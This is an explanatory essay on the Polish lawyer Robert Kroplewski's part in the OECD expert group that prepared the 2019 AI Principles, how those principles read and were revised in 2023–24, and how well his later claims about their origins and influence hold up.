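# Robert Kroplewski and the OECD AI Principles

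## Who is Robert Kroplewski, and what part did he have in the OECD expert group?

Robert Kroplewski is a Polish lawyer who works on technology and media law. From 2016 to 2024 he was plenipotentiary for the information society to Poland's minister for digital affairs, acting for the minister in that field. In that role he sat on an expert group that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up in 2018 to work out what principles for artificial intelligence should cover. The group's work contributed to the OECD Council's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of 22 May 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles.

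### From broadcasting law to AI

Kroplewski studied law at the University of Gdańsk and later took postgraduate courses in intellectual property, competition and computer law at the Jagiellonian University. He has practised since 1994 and has run his own firm since 2000. Much of his career before government was in broadcasting. According to *Robert Kroplewski*, a speaker page from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, he headed the legal department of the National Broadcasting Council, Poland's regulator for radio and television, from 2004 to 2006. He then advised the telecoms regulator, the culture ministry and a parliamentary committee, and ran the legal office of the public broadcaster Telewizja Polska until 2016. Bruegel dates his start at the broadcaster to 2011, while Instytut Sobieskiego, a Polish think tank that lists him as an expert, gives 2012.

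Kroplewski turned to AI late in his career. The first AI post in his published biographies is a seat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, from June 2018. He joined the OECD group a few months later. He joined both as a lawyer with long experience of media regulation, not as a computer scientist.

### What an OECD recommendation is, and what "trustworthy" means in it

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 members (36 in May 2019), mostly wealthy democracies. Governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards, and they have produced around 460 legal instruments there since 1961. Decisions of the OECD Council bind every member that does not abstain, but Recommendations are not legally binding. According to the OECD's notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation is a political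 commitment, and other governments expect those that sign up, called Adherents, to do their best to implement it.

Non-binding texts can still influence laws. When the OECD (2019) announced the AI principles, it pointed to its Privacy Guidelines, which are also non-binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The phrase "trustworthy AI" recurs throughout the OECD's work on AI. It means AI that people have good reason to rely on, because it respects their rights, works safely, can explain its results in terms they can challenge, and has someone answerable for it. If a bank uses AI to score credit, for example, an applicant who is refused a loan should be able to learn roughly why, contest the result, and find a person or firm responsible for it. The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "trustworthy", so readers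 have to infer its meaning from the principles as a whole. The motive for trustworthiness is economic as well as ethical. The preamble calls it "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI", since people who distrust the technology will not use it.

"Human-centred AI" means AI designed and governed to serve people, with human rights, dignity and autonomy as limits on its use. The phrase is older than the expert group. Ministers of the G7, seven large advanced economies, had agreed on a human-centred approach to AI in Turin in September 2017.

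### From the expert group to the adopted text

The OECD had been working on AI policy since 2016. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of government delegates now called the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form a group of experts. The committee wanted the group to "scope" principles that would foster trust in and adoption of AI, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The experts would propose what the principles should cover, while governments would remain responsible for the legal text.

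The OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* lists the dates of the group's four meetings. The first two took place in Paris, on 24–25 September and 12 November 2018. Trade unions had two representatives in the group. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, describes a wide brief that included democratic values, operating requirements for AI systems and guidelines for national policy.

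That month the group also set up two subgroups, one to describe what an AI system is and the other its lifecycle. The OECD's *The technical landscape* sets out their results, which are the most concrete work the experts produced. The first subgroup broke an AI system into three parts. Sensors collect data from an environment, an operational logic turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet given objectives, and actuators act on the environment. Sensors and actuators may be machines or people. In the credit example, the data are past repayments and a set of rules, the logic is a statistical model, the output is a score, and the result is that somebody gets a loan or does not.

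The second subgroup divided the life of a system into four phases:

- design, data and modelling
- verification and validation
- deployment
- operation and monitoring

Developers often go back and forth between these phases. This description of the lifecycle has a legal use. The Recommendation defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in the lifecycle, so the description helps determine whom the principles address.

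Members of the expert group presented draft principles at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 15 January 2019 and planned to release a final version in Dubai the next month, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*. The group held its third meeting at MIT on 16–17 January. The visit also included a half-day machine learning class, where OECD experts trained and tested a neural network, MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future* reported.

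The experts last met in Dubai on 8–9 February, alongside the World Government Summit. There they agreed on "a set of proposed values and policies", as the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said in Barcelona on 25 February (*Remarks by Angel Gurría*, 2019). He hoped that governments would turn them into guidelines by the middle of the year. The experts had met on seven days over four and a half months.

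The experts' final document contained principles on matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, as well as proposals for national policy and the two technical descriptions. The committee of governments drew on this document and consulted other OECD bodies to prepare the draft Recommendation, which it approved at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Pam Dixon, head of the World Privacy Forum, a civil society group, was a member of the expert group and also attended the committee. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019), Dixon wrote that the committee approved the draft at about 4 p.m. on Friday 15 March. Ministers adopted the text in Paris on 22 May. All 36 members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

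Accounts differ on how much the experts contributed to the principles. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) credits them with "foundational work in developing a scoping proposal". According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles. This Harvard institute had two members in the group. At a 2021 event summarised by the OECD (2022), a speaker for Korea, which had chaired the group, went further and called it "the expert group that developed the Principles".

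The more modest versions fit the formal record better, since a committee of governments drafted and approved the legal text. But the committee and the expert group were more closely connected than this suggests. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired both, and in at least one place the experts' language went into the Recommendation almost unchanged. They had described an AI system in one sentence as a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives" and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment. The 2019 definition, which *Kodeks etyczny AI* (Kroplewski, 2021) reproduces in Polish, is the same sentence. The governments also kept the experts' remark about varying levels of autonomy, but dropped the passage in between, on how a system perceives its environment, builds a model and draws inferences from it.

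### Who sat in the group

The OECD's list of the expert group's members has 55 names. Thirty-one were in the delegations of 23 countries, including Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members. Two came from the European Commission, four from business, two from trade unions, and three from civil society and the technical community combined. The other 13 were experts the OECD had invited individually.

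| Part of the group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Governments | Wonki Min (Korea, chair), Adam Murray (US State Department), Robert Kroplewski (Poland) |
| Companies | Carolyn Nguyen (Microsoft), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
| Trade unions | Anna Byhovskaya (Trade Union Advisory Committee), Christina Colclough (UNI Global Union) |
| Civil society | Marc Rotenberg (Electronic Privacy Information Center), Pam Dixon (World Privacy Forum) |
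| Universities and research institutes | Urs Gasser (Harvard), Jonathan Frankle (MIT), Nozha Boujemaa (Inria, France) |

The categories overlap, because some governments sent academics. Slovenia's member, Marko Grobelnik, was an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute. He and Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecoms regulator moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Boujemaa and Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation moderated the subgroup on the lifecycle.

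Kroplewski is the only Polish member listed. Korea and the United States had three members each, and France and Japan had two each, but having only one was not unusual, and Germany and the United Kingdom had no more than that. He did not moderate either subgroup. It is unclear whether he took part in one as an ordinary member, because the OECD names the moderators and some outside contributors but does not list the subgroups' members.

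He also seems to have joined late. The OECD's *Robert Kroplewski* page on its AI policy site dates his nomination to November 2018, after the first meeting. If that is right, he attended at most three of the four meetings as a member. The page gives no day, so he may not have been a member by the second meeting, on 12 November. The delay may not have reduced his influence much, because the subgroups only started that month and the final agreement was three months away.

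### What is known of his own contribution

Web searches in Polish and English found no minutes, ministry notice or interview showing what Kroplewski proposed in the group. Nobody, including Kroplewski, appears to have publicly credited him with a particular principle, phrase or amendment.

Other participants' contributions are better documented. The trade unions published their priorities, which included a right to an explanation, funds to help workers through the transition, and a rule that nobody should ever "humanise" robots or AI. Readers can compare these with the final text. USCIB, a US business association, was less specific. It wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation, but it was praising its own members, and its statement does not establish what they changed. There is no such claim about Kroplewski from the time of the negotiations.

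The available evidence of his part in the group is later and indirect. The OECD's event speaker page, *Robert Kroplewski*, describes him as a co-author of "papers and deliverables" of the several international expert groups he belonged to, without specifying which parts he wrote. For a group that issued its results collectively, "co-author" may mean little more than "member". In *Autonomia kontra automatyzacja* (2020), a set of lecture slides, Kroplewski credits the diagram of an AI system to the expert group and to Grobelnik.

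In his 2021 essay, Kroplewski makes a larger claim for Poland, writing that the idea of trust as a basis for international consensus "also came from Poland", from experts who had worked with the digital ministry and had grounded their ethics in human dignity. He probably means the group behind the recommendations for Polish AI policy that the ministry issued on 9 November 2018 (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2018), three days before the OECD group's second meeting. The timing would have allowed him to take their ideas to Paris, but he does not say whether he did so or what became of them there.

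The OECD group's influence on Polish policy is easier to document. On 26 February 2019, less than three weeks after the Dubai meeting, four Polish ministers signed a memorandum creating a team to draft a national AI policy, led jointly by Kroplewski and Jan Filip Staniłko of the technology ministry. The team's August 2019 draft, the Polish government's *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019–2027* (2019), took its definition of AI from the recommendations of the OECD and EU expert groups, both of which had included Kroplewski.

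The OECD has used the abbreviation AIGO for two different bodies. In 2018–19 it meant the expert group that scoped the principles, and since 2022 it has meant the Working Party on AI Governance, a formal body of government delegates. Instytut Sobieskiego lists Kroplewski as vice-chairman of AIGO in 2022–2023, which refers to the Working Party. He was an ordinary member of the earlier expert group.

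## What do the OECD AI Principles say, and how have they changed?

The Recommendation's operative text fills about five pages and contains a preamble, five definitions, five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. OECD governments have revised it twice. In November 2023 they rewrote the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 they amended all ten principles and recommendations, in some cases by only a word or two.

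### What counts as an AI system, and who is an AI actor

The OECD's current text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or other outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It does so for "explicit or implicit objectives". AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

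The 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase that suits a bank's model for predicting missed payments better than it suits a chatbot. A chatbot's developer trains it on a huge body of text, users give it instructions the developer never saw, and nobody writes down all its objectives. The governments added "content" because the Recommendation was meant to cover generative AI, and an essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision. They also added "infers", restoring part of the experts' description that they had cut in 2019. People and organisations are still responsible under the accountability principle, even though the definition no longer includes "human-defined".

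The definition of the AI system lifecycle now has seven phases instead of four. The OECD considers the new version clearer but the same in substance. Retirement is now a separate phase after operation and monitoring. The model-building phase now explicitly includes adapting an existing model to a specific task. A firm that adapts a model it has bought is therefore an "AI actor", as are the company that built the model and those who deploy or operate a system. People who are only affected by a system are "stakeholders", a wider category that includes AI actors.

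A law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI, so if two countries define it differently, the same scoring software could need a risk assessment in one and be exempt in the other. The OECD (2024) noted in its report to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the 2023 definition. The timing helped, as EU legislators were still finishing the AI Act when the OECD changed its text. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy site, describes the hope that national rules will be "different but not conflicting". A common definition is only a first step, since two laws can cover the same systems and still impose incompatible duties.

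### The five principles

Under the first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, all stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, for example by including underrepresented groups, extending human abilities, reducing inequalities and protecting the environment. The principle sets a direction without imposing any specific duty. It uses the phrase "responsible stewardship", which Kroplewski interprets in his own way.

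Under the second principle, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout an AI system's lifecycle. These include fairness, privacy, non-discrimination, dignity, individual autonomy and labour rights. AI actors should also have safeguards, such as the capacity for human agency and oversight, and should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression.

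Under the third principle, transparency and explainability, AI actors should give people meaningful information for four purposes:

- to understand in general what AI systems can and cannot do
- to know when they are dealing with one, including at work
- to understand an output that affects them
- to challenge an output that harms them

The fourth principle is robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety or security risks. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. Where technically feasible, there should also be mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", which the OECD connects with people's ability to find accurate and varied sources. Unlike the other four, this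 principle does not specify who should carry it out, but a general clause calls on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles.

The fifth principle, accountability, makes AI actors answerable for ensuring that their systems work properly and for respecting the other four principles. They should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse an output and answer questions about it. They should also manage risks at every phase of the system's lifecycle, working with suppliers and users where appropriate. These risks include harmful bias and threats to safety, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property.

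### The recommendations to governments

The other half of the Recommendation is about public policy. Governments should give special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises as they carry out five tasks:

- **Research:** invest in AI research and open science, including work on social and legal questions, and support open-source tools and representative open datasets.
- **Infrastructure:** widen access to data, computing power and connectivity, and consider mechanisms such as data trusts, through which people or organisations manage shared data together.
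- **Regulation:** review existing rules, let developers test systems in controlled settings, and work with other countries so that their rules are compatible.
- **Work:** teach people the skills to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces through training, social protection and access to new jobs.
- **International co-operation:** share knowledge, develop global technical standards, and measure progress with comparable indicators.

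These recommendations show that the text is also an economic programme. Governments undertake to encourage AI as well as to limit its harms. The clause on regulation, which says they should adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", combines both aims.

### What the 2024 revision changed

| Subject | 2019 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
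| Misuse | Systems should withstand foreseeable misuse | Safeguards should also address intentional and unintentional misuse, and uses outside the intended purpose |
| Disinformation | No mention | AI actors should address it while respecting freedom of expression |
| Plain information about an output | For people whom it harms, so that they can challenge it | For everyone it affects, "where feasible and useful" |
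| Harmful or undesired behaviour | No provision for stopping a system | Ability to override, repair or safely decommission it |
| Environment | Protecting natural environments | The same, with environmental sustainability as a stated aim |
| Traceability and risk management | Part of robustness, security and safety | Part of accountability |

It is hard to judge whether the new wording on human control is weaker than the old. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, while "oversight" could allow a system to decide by itself as long as a person watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. But "agency" keeps some of the older meaning, and oversight is easier to put into practice because a company can specify who monitors a system and when they step in. The report to ministers proposed the new phrase without explaining why it should replace the old one.

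The provision on overriding and decommissioning strengthens human control. The OECD linked it to discussions of the risk that people could lose control over AI systems, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That link is in some tension with the OECD's claim, in its post on the revision, that the principles deal with tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

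The governments strengthened the provisions on explanations in some ways and weakened them in others. More people should now receive plain information, and it should cover the sources of the data as well as the factors and logic behind an output. But the governments also added the qualifier "where feasible and useful", and the information for challenging an output no longer has to be plain. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes this change as a move from understanding outputs to challenging them, but a comparison of the two official texts shows a move in the opposite direction.

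The OECD moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because they apply to all the principles and every phase of the lifecycle. The move changed little in substance, but it affects research that uses the principles as categories. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the five principles. After the revision, the share under accountability rose to 32 per cent because the requirements were sorted differently, not because of any new law.

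The environmental change is also small, since the 2019 text already mentioned natural environments. The OECD made the change because of the energy and water that AI computing uses, but the revised principle sets no target and does not require anyone to publish consumption figures.

### An illustration: a bank refuses a loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A scoring model that the bank bought from a software company gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down. The bank and the software company are both AI actors, and the applicant is a stakeholder.

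The first principle gives her little to rely on. It gives the bank and the developer a reason to check whether the model excludes people with short credit histories, such as young people or recent immigrants, but it doesn't entitle her to a loan.

Under the second principle, she could expect the bank to respect her privacy and not discriminate against her. The developer should test the model for unfair differences between groups, and the bank should repeat the test on its own customers. She might not be entitled to have a member of staff review her case, because the text gives human oversight only as an example of a safeguard, and safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context". The bank could argue that checking a sample of decisions each month is enough.

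The third principle is the most useful to her. The bank should tell her that an AI system was involved and explain in plain terms what counted against her, perhaps two missed payments and a high level of debt. To do this, it needs adequate documentation from the developer. If the model is very complex, the bank may reply that a plain explanation is not feasible. That reply deserves some suspicion, because feasibility depends partly on which model the bank chose, and with a simple statistical model it can usually say which factors mattered. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* describes a trade-off between performance and interpretability, and suggests that where the consequences are substantial, a slightly less accurate model may be acceptable if people can understand its decisions much better.

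Even if the bank is right about feasibility, it should still give her enough information to challenge the refusal, because "where feasible and useful" applies to information for understanding an output, not to information for challenging one. Both kinds of information are subject to a looser qualifier, that they should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art.

The fourth principle concerns the model's reliability. The developer should make sure it still works if, say, a recession changes how people repay their debts, and both firms should protect it from tampering. If the bank finds that the model has begun to reject nearly everyone from one district, somebody should be able to override it or switch it off. This applies "as appropriate", and the text does not specify whether that person should work for the bank or the developer.

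Accountability raises the same difficulty. The bank should keep a record of the data and model version used in the refusal, and the developer should be able to explain how it trained the model. Each is answerable according to its role, the context and the state of the art. If the training data were at fault, the bank could blame the developer for supplying the data, and the developer could blame the bank for using the model on the wrong customers. The principles encourage the two to co-operate but do not divide liability between them.

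If she lives in the EU, she has stronger protection under data protection law. The World Bank's *Screening and approving customer* notes that this law protects consumers from decisions based only on automated processing and lets them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. She could ask a regulator or a court to enforce those rights, which she could not do with the OECD principles alone.

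### Legal force, and the dispute over it

No court enforces the Recommendation, and there are no sanctions for ignoring it. It is a political commitment, and the pressure to keep it comes from other governments and from the public at home. No member abstained from it in 2019. In an earlier edition of its notes to the text, the OECD wrote that members who do not intend to follow a Recommendation usually abstain, and that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force".

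The other source of pressure is periodic reporting. In 2019 governments instructed their digital committee to report to the OECD Council within five years and "regularly thereafter". Since 2024 the committee has had to report within five years of that year's revision and at least every ten years after that. The next report is due by May 2029, and the one after that could come as late as 2039. Ten years is a long gap for AI, given that ChatGPT appeared only three and a half years after governments adopted the principles.

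The 2024 report suggests that the scrutiny is mild. Governments supply much of the information themselves, through a twice-yearly OECD survey of national policies. The OECD found evidence of progress on all ten principles and recommendations, and did not name any government as falling short. Its evidence is mostly strategies, guidelines, laws and funding programmes. These show that governments are active, but they are weak evidence that someone refused a loan now gets a better explanation.

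The Polish legal scholar Kubiak Cyrul made the most direct criticism of the wording. *Rekomendacje OECD jako ramy etyczne i prawne dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji* (2020) objects that the guidance is very general and sets out no rights or duties. The guidance does not oblige states to guarantee human rights or make them responsible for protecting people from AI systems. It shifts most of the burden to private companies, but gives even them no concrete standards of care and liability. The paper addresses the 2019 text, but the revisions have not met its main objection, as the loan example shows.

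Some of the governments that signed the principles have made similar complaints. In replies to an OECD questionnaire in the winter of 2023–24, they said their main problem was turning such broad principles into practical measures. Several added that the principles may not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation.

In February 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on due diligence, the checks a firm should make to find and deal with harms connected to its business. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the guidance is meant to help firms implement both the AI principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. It goes some way towards providing the standards of care that Kubiak Cyrul found missing, but does not address the point about the duties of states.

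The defence of the wording is that its flexibility made broad agreement possible. The OECD argues in its post that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own laws and capacities, at a pace they can manage. This argument has some merit, because the EU has passed a general law on AI and the United Kingdom has preferred to leave the matter to existing sector regulators, yet both can accept the same principles. A text with precise duties would probably have forced them to settle that difference first. Nobody can test the claim properly, because governments did not try to negotiate a binding version in 2019. The nearest comparison is the Council of Europe's convention, which is meant to bind the states that join it. Its drafters finished in March 2024, nearly five years after the OECD text, and borrowed the OECD's definition.

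The agreement is also limited because most poorer countries could only sign a text that others had written. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI*, from a British research programme on development, says that the OECD gives low- and middle-income countries no forum for negotiation. That is slightly overstated, since Mexico and Colombia are members.

The critics and the defenders disagree less than they seem to, since both expect the Recommendation to take effect mainly through national law. Kubiak Cyrul considered it a solid foundation for later law, and the OECD accepts in its post that the Recommendation's effect depends on how countries build it into their strategies and regulations. Each government remains free to decide whether to pass such laws.

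## How does Kroplewski interpret the principles, and do his claims hold up?

Kroplewski sees the Recommendation's looseness as a strength, while Kubiak Cyrul objects that it is too general. In his 2021 essay, Kroplewski calls it a breakthrough because governments can put it into practice and it is flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. He wrote this as a serving official about a text he had helped prepare, so a favourable account is to be expected. He also makes several claims about where the ideas came from and how far they spread, which readers can check against other documents.

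### The argument for moving first

Kroplewski argues that, with free trade and an open internet, the first successful player often shapes a digital market, and he expects the same to happen with AI ethics. If one company or country with global reach sets the rules, everyone else may have to accept them, even if those rules ignore local ethical traditions or give too little weight to transparency and auditing. He thought governments had a brief opportunity to prevent this, because new technology firms had unsettled the old economic centres and the tension between the two left room for an international agreement before competition determined the rules.

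The later spread of the OECD's definition of an AI system is good evidence for part of this, because other drafters could copy an early text. But the analogy with markets is weak in one respect. A firm that has built its products around a technical standard finds it expensive to switch, whereas a government can sign the OECD principles, sign another organisation's principles two years later, and then pass a law that goes further than either. Kroplewski himself writes that the international organisations working on AI do not compete over standards but complement each other. His title is roughly "AI code of ethics: the pioneers will impose the standard", but if the organisations do not compete, there is less of a race than it suggests.

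His worry about local traditions also applies to the OECD, since most poorer countries had no say in the text of its principles. He would presumably answer that a standard agreed by several dozen governments is better than one set by a single company, and that seems right.

### Care, autonomy and a European "third way"

The Recommendation does not define "responsible stewardship". Polish writers, including Kubiak Cyrul, usually translate it as *odpowiedzialne zarządzanie*, which means little more than responsible management. Kroplewski also uses this translation, but says the English phrase means management combined with *piecza*, a word for care that Polish family law uses for parents' care of a child. He considers this especially important for human oversight. A person who has something in their care remains answerable for it after handing over a task, and he wants people to keep oversight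 even when they delegate decisions to a machine. On this reading, a bank that lets a model decide on loans is still responsible for the applicants. The Recommendation's wording allows this reading but does not require it.

In his 2020 slides, whose title translates as "Autonomy versus automation", Kroplewski calls the relation between human autonomy and machines that learn the central challenge for AI. He also offers a "compass" of human dignity, well-being and protection from harm for cases where values conflict, and links it to UNESCO's draft code of ethics. The slides do not rank the three, so the compass would not settle, for example, whether a hospital should use an opaque system that saves more patients than one its doctors can explain.

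The slides also sort ethical systems by civilisation, using a scheme from the Polish historian Feliks Koneczny. Europe stands for humanism, individualism and freedom, North America for utilitarianism, and China for the efficiency of a single ruling power. The essay has a milder version, in which trustworthy AI is to be a brand that shows the EU can offer a third way beside a "utilitarian" American model and a Chinese one built on "social cohesion". The wish for a European alternative was common in Poland at the time. *Iloraz sztucznej inteligencji* (Marczuk, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2019), a report commissioned by Microsoft's Polish branch, described EU policy as an effort to keep AI from being developed only in the United States and China.

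It is hard to see how trustworthy AI can be both a European brand and a global standard that the United States has also signed. Kroplewski acknowledges that the contrast was fading. He notes that a new American strategy referred directly to the OECD text, and that the EU and the United States endorsed trustworthy AI in a joint declaration in Pittsburgh. This is a success for someone who wants international agreement, but it makes the EU's position less distinctive.

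### Did trust and dignity come from Poland?

Kroplewski claims that the idea of trust as a basis for consensus "also came from Poland". If he means that the OECD got the idea from Polish experts, the dates do not fit. OECD governments already wanted principles that would foster trust in AI when they agreed in May 2018 to set up the expert group. The Polish experts' report, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce* (2018), came out about six months later.

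The Polish experts warned that opaque algorithms could undermine trust and so hold back the technology. They proposed a publicly funded centre whose tasks would include building public trust in AI, and an education programme to strengthen people's trust in the technology, in the firms that deploy it and in the government as the programme's patron. But these are aims for policy within Poland, and the ethics chapter does not present trust as something on which states with different values might agree.

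The weak reading, that Poles arrived at similar ideas independently, has more support. The minister's foreword describes many months of work, so the ideas were older than the report. Kroplewski led the ministry's AI team and advised on both the funding and the ethics parts of the report, so he knew the material well when he joined the OECD group that same month. However, nothing shows that he argued for it there.

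He has a better case on dignity. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's experts called inalienable human dignity the basic value, rooted in Polish and European tradition, and wanted it to guide ethical standards and law. In the OECD text, dignity is only one item in a long list of values. When Kroplewski puts dignity at the root of AI ethics, he is reading the Recommendation with the Polish report's priorities in mind. Kubiak Cyrul also identifies respect for human autonomy and dignity, together with human rights and democratic values, as the central element of the OECD text.

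### Did the OECD text inspire the EU's guidelines?

Kroplewski says the Recommendation was the first official document to highlight the concept of trustworthy AI. He also says it inspired three texts: ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, policy and investment recommendations, and ALTAI, a checklist for organisations to assess their own systems. The EU expert group, of which he was a member, wrote all three for the European Commission.

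The dates are also a problem here. Kubiak Cyrul dates the guidelines to 8 April 2019, six weeks before ministers adopted the Recommendation. The EU group had published a draft with "trustworthy AI" in the title in December 2018, before the OECD experts had agreed on their proposals.

The claim to be first is defensible if "official" means that governments agreed to the text. The Commission appointed the EU group, but its members worked as independent experts, and governments did not negotiate or adopt its guidelines as they did the Recommendation. Kroplewski does not spell out this distinction, but a lawyer could reasonably have it in mind.

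It does not support the claim about inspiration, because the EU experts could not have drawn on a text that did not yet exist in its final form. They could have drawn on the OECD experts' proposals, which were ready two months before the guidelines. Kubiak Cyrul finds the similarity between the two sets of principles unsurprising, because Commission representatives sat in the OECD group. Kroplewski was in both the OECD and EU groups. But people with ties to both sides could have carried ideas in either direction, and the December draft makes it at least as likely that some went from the EU to the OECD.

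The other two EU texts came out after the Recommendation, in June 2019 and July 2020, so the OECD could have influenced them, but ALTAI mainly turns the EU guidelines' own requirements into questions. Kroplewski's 2020 slides give a more convincing picture than his essay. They include the OECD group's diagram of an AI system alongside a diagram of the AI lifecycle from the EU guidelines, as one would expect if the two groups had worked in parallel.

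### Did China and Russia accept OECD ideas through UNESCO?

China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, but Kroplewski argues that they accepted a text "based on" its Recommendation when UNESCO's members adopted their own recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO (2021) dates the adoption to 23 November 2021, a day earlier than he does.

UNESCO's text grew out of a report by its own commission on the ethics of science and technology, and the work lasted from April 2020 to November 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who worked on the text, gave this account in IGF's *Town Hall #63 Impact the Future* (2023), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that Kroplewski moderated. The preamble cites more than twenty conventions, declarations and other texts, mostly on human rights, but it mentions the work of other intergovernmental organisations only in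 general terms and does not name the OECD. UNESCO also declined to adopt a single definition of AI, on the grounds that it would have to keep changing.

UNESCO's wording is closer to the OECD's than this history suggests. UNESCO describes AI systems much as the OECD did in 2019, as producing outcomes such as predictions and decisions in physical and virtual environments with varying degrees of autonomy. It also defines AI actors by their part in a system's lifecycle, although its lifecycle starts with research and its actors include end users. Ruttkamp-Bloem lists "human oversight and determination" among UNESCO's principles, and the OECD used the phrase "human determination" in 2019.

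But UNESCO probably drew on other sources besides the OECD. Its list of AI methods (deep and reinforcement learning, planning, scheduling, knowledge representation, search and optimisation) follows the EU expert group's definition of AI, which Kubiak Cyrul quotes in full, almost item by item. UNESCO also says much more than the OECD about gender equality, culture, ecosystems and poorer countries, which it considers under-represented in debates on AI ethics. "Based on" is therefore too strong, though "partly influenced by" would be fair.

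It is also unclear how much China and Russia accepted in practice. UNESCO asks states to apply the text voluntarily, in line with their own constitutional practice and system of government. Two governments can endorse human dignity on those terms and still treat surveillance very differently. Kroplewski has better evidence elsewhere in his essay, where he notes that G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, took up the OECD principles in June 2019. That endorsement was more direct than the one through UNESCO, though no more binding.

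### Will people stay in control?

The essay appeared in *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), an issue of the Gdańsk magazine Pomorski Thinkletter. Kroplewski answers the question in the issue's subtitle, who will program whom, by saying that people will program AI and gain the tools to protect themselves from its dominance. His optimism depends on governments keeping up their efforts, developers building systems that people can oversee, and countries co-ordinating resources such as data, computing power and funding.

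The novelist Jacek Dukaj reaches a much darker conclusion in the same issue. He sees AI as the latest stage of a long process in which people have moved reasoning outside their own heads, first into speech, then into writing, and now into machines that manipulate symbols without understanding them. He argues that people can lose their agency without a tyrant or a conspiracy. They will follow a machine's advice on work, health and relationships because it is better than their own judgement. They will still be free to ignore it, but doing so would be a mistake. After two or three generations, Dukaj expects people to follow such advice by reflex, as they already follow satellite navigation. They may be happy, and may not understand what their grandparents thought had been lost.

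This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human oversight. Suppose a bank employee can overrule the loan model but knows that it predicts missed payments better than she does. She has good reason to approve its decision every time. The bank would comply with the principle, but the model would in effect be making the decisions. UNESCO's members shared some of this concern and wrote that AI could undermine people's sense of agency in the long run.

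Kroplewski's best reply comes from a concession by Dukaj, who writes that people would resist the easier option only under very strong artificial pressure. Law can supply that pressure. A legislature can require a bank to offer human review whether or not most customers want it, and can keep some decisions for people even if machines would make them more accurately. Societies already accept some inefficiency for the sake of self-government, for example by holding elections instead of letting experts choose the government.

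Dukaj could respond that legislators and voters will change too, and that people who grew up with good automated advice will see no reason to pass such laws. Jan Szomburg, who wrote the issue's introduction, places his hope in a minority who demand more of themselves than circumstances require and may end up defending everyone else's freedom. That is possible, but it depends on people's character, and no policy follows from it.

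*(Nasza) przyszłość z AI*, from the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), reports that Kroplewski made an argument similar to his essay's at a 2023 conference in Warsaw. He said that with the right values and regulation, people can steadily strengthen their position in relation to AI and solve problems as they appear. This is a sensible approach to harms that people notice, such as discrimination or unsafe products. It is less suited to Dukaj's problem, because people may never recognize a gradual loss of agency as a problem if it feels like convenience.

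### From trust to compassion

Kroplewski's slides from 2020 state that AI cannot think and that a robot, even one with self-learning software, can interact with people only within very precise limits and cannot form a real social relationship. The claim about precise limits no longer holds, since today's language models converse on almost any subject and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether such systems can think or have a relationship with anyone is still disputed. He also said that people had made no noticeable progress in understanding how AI works. That claim holds up better, though researchers can now explain some of what happens inside a large model, but far from all of it.

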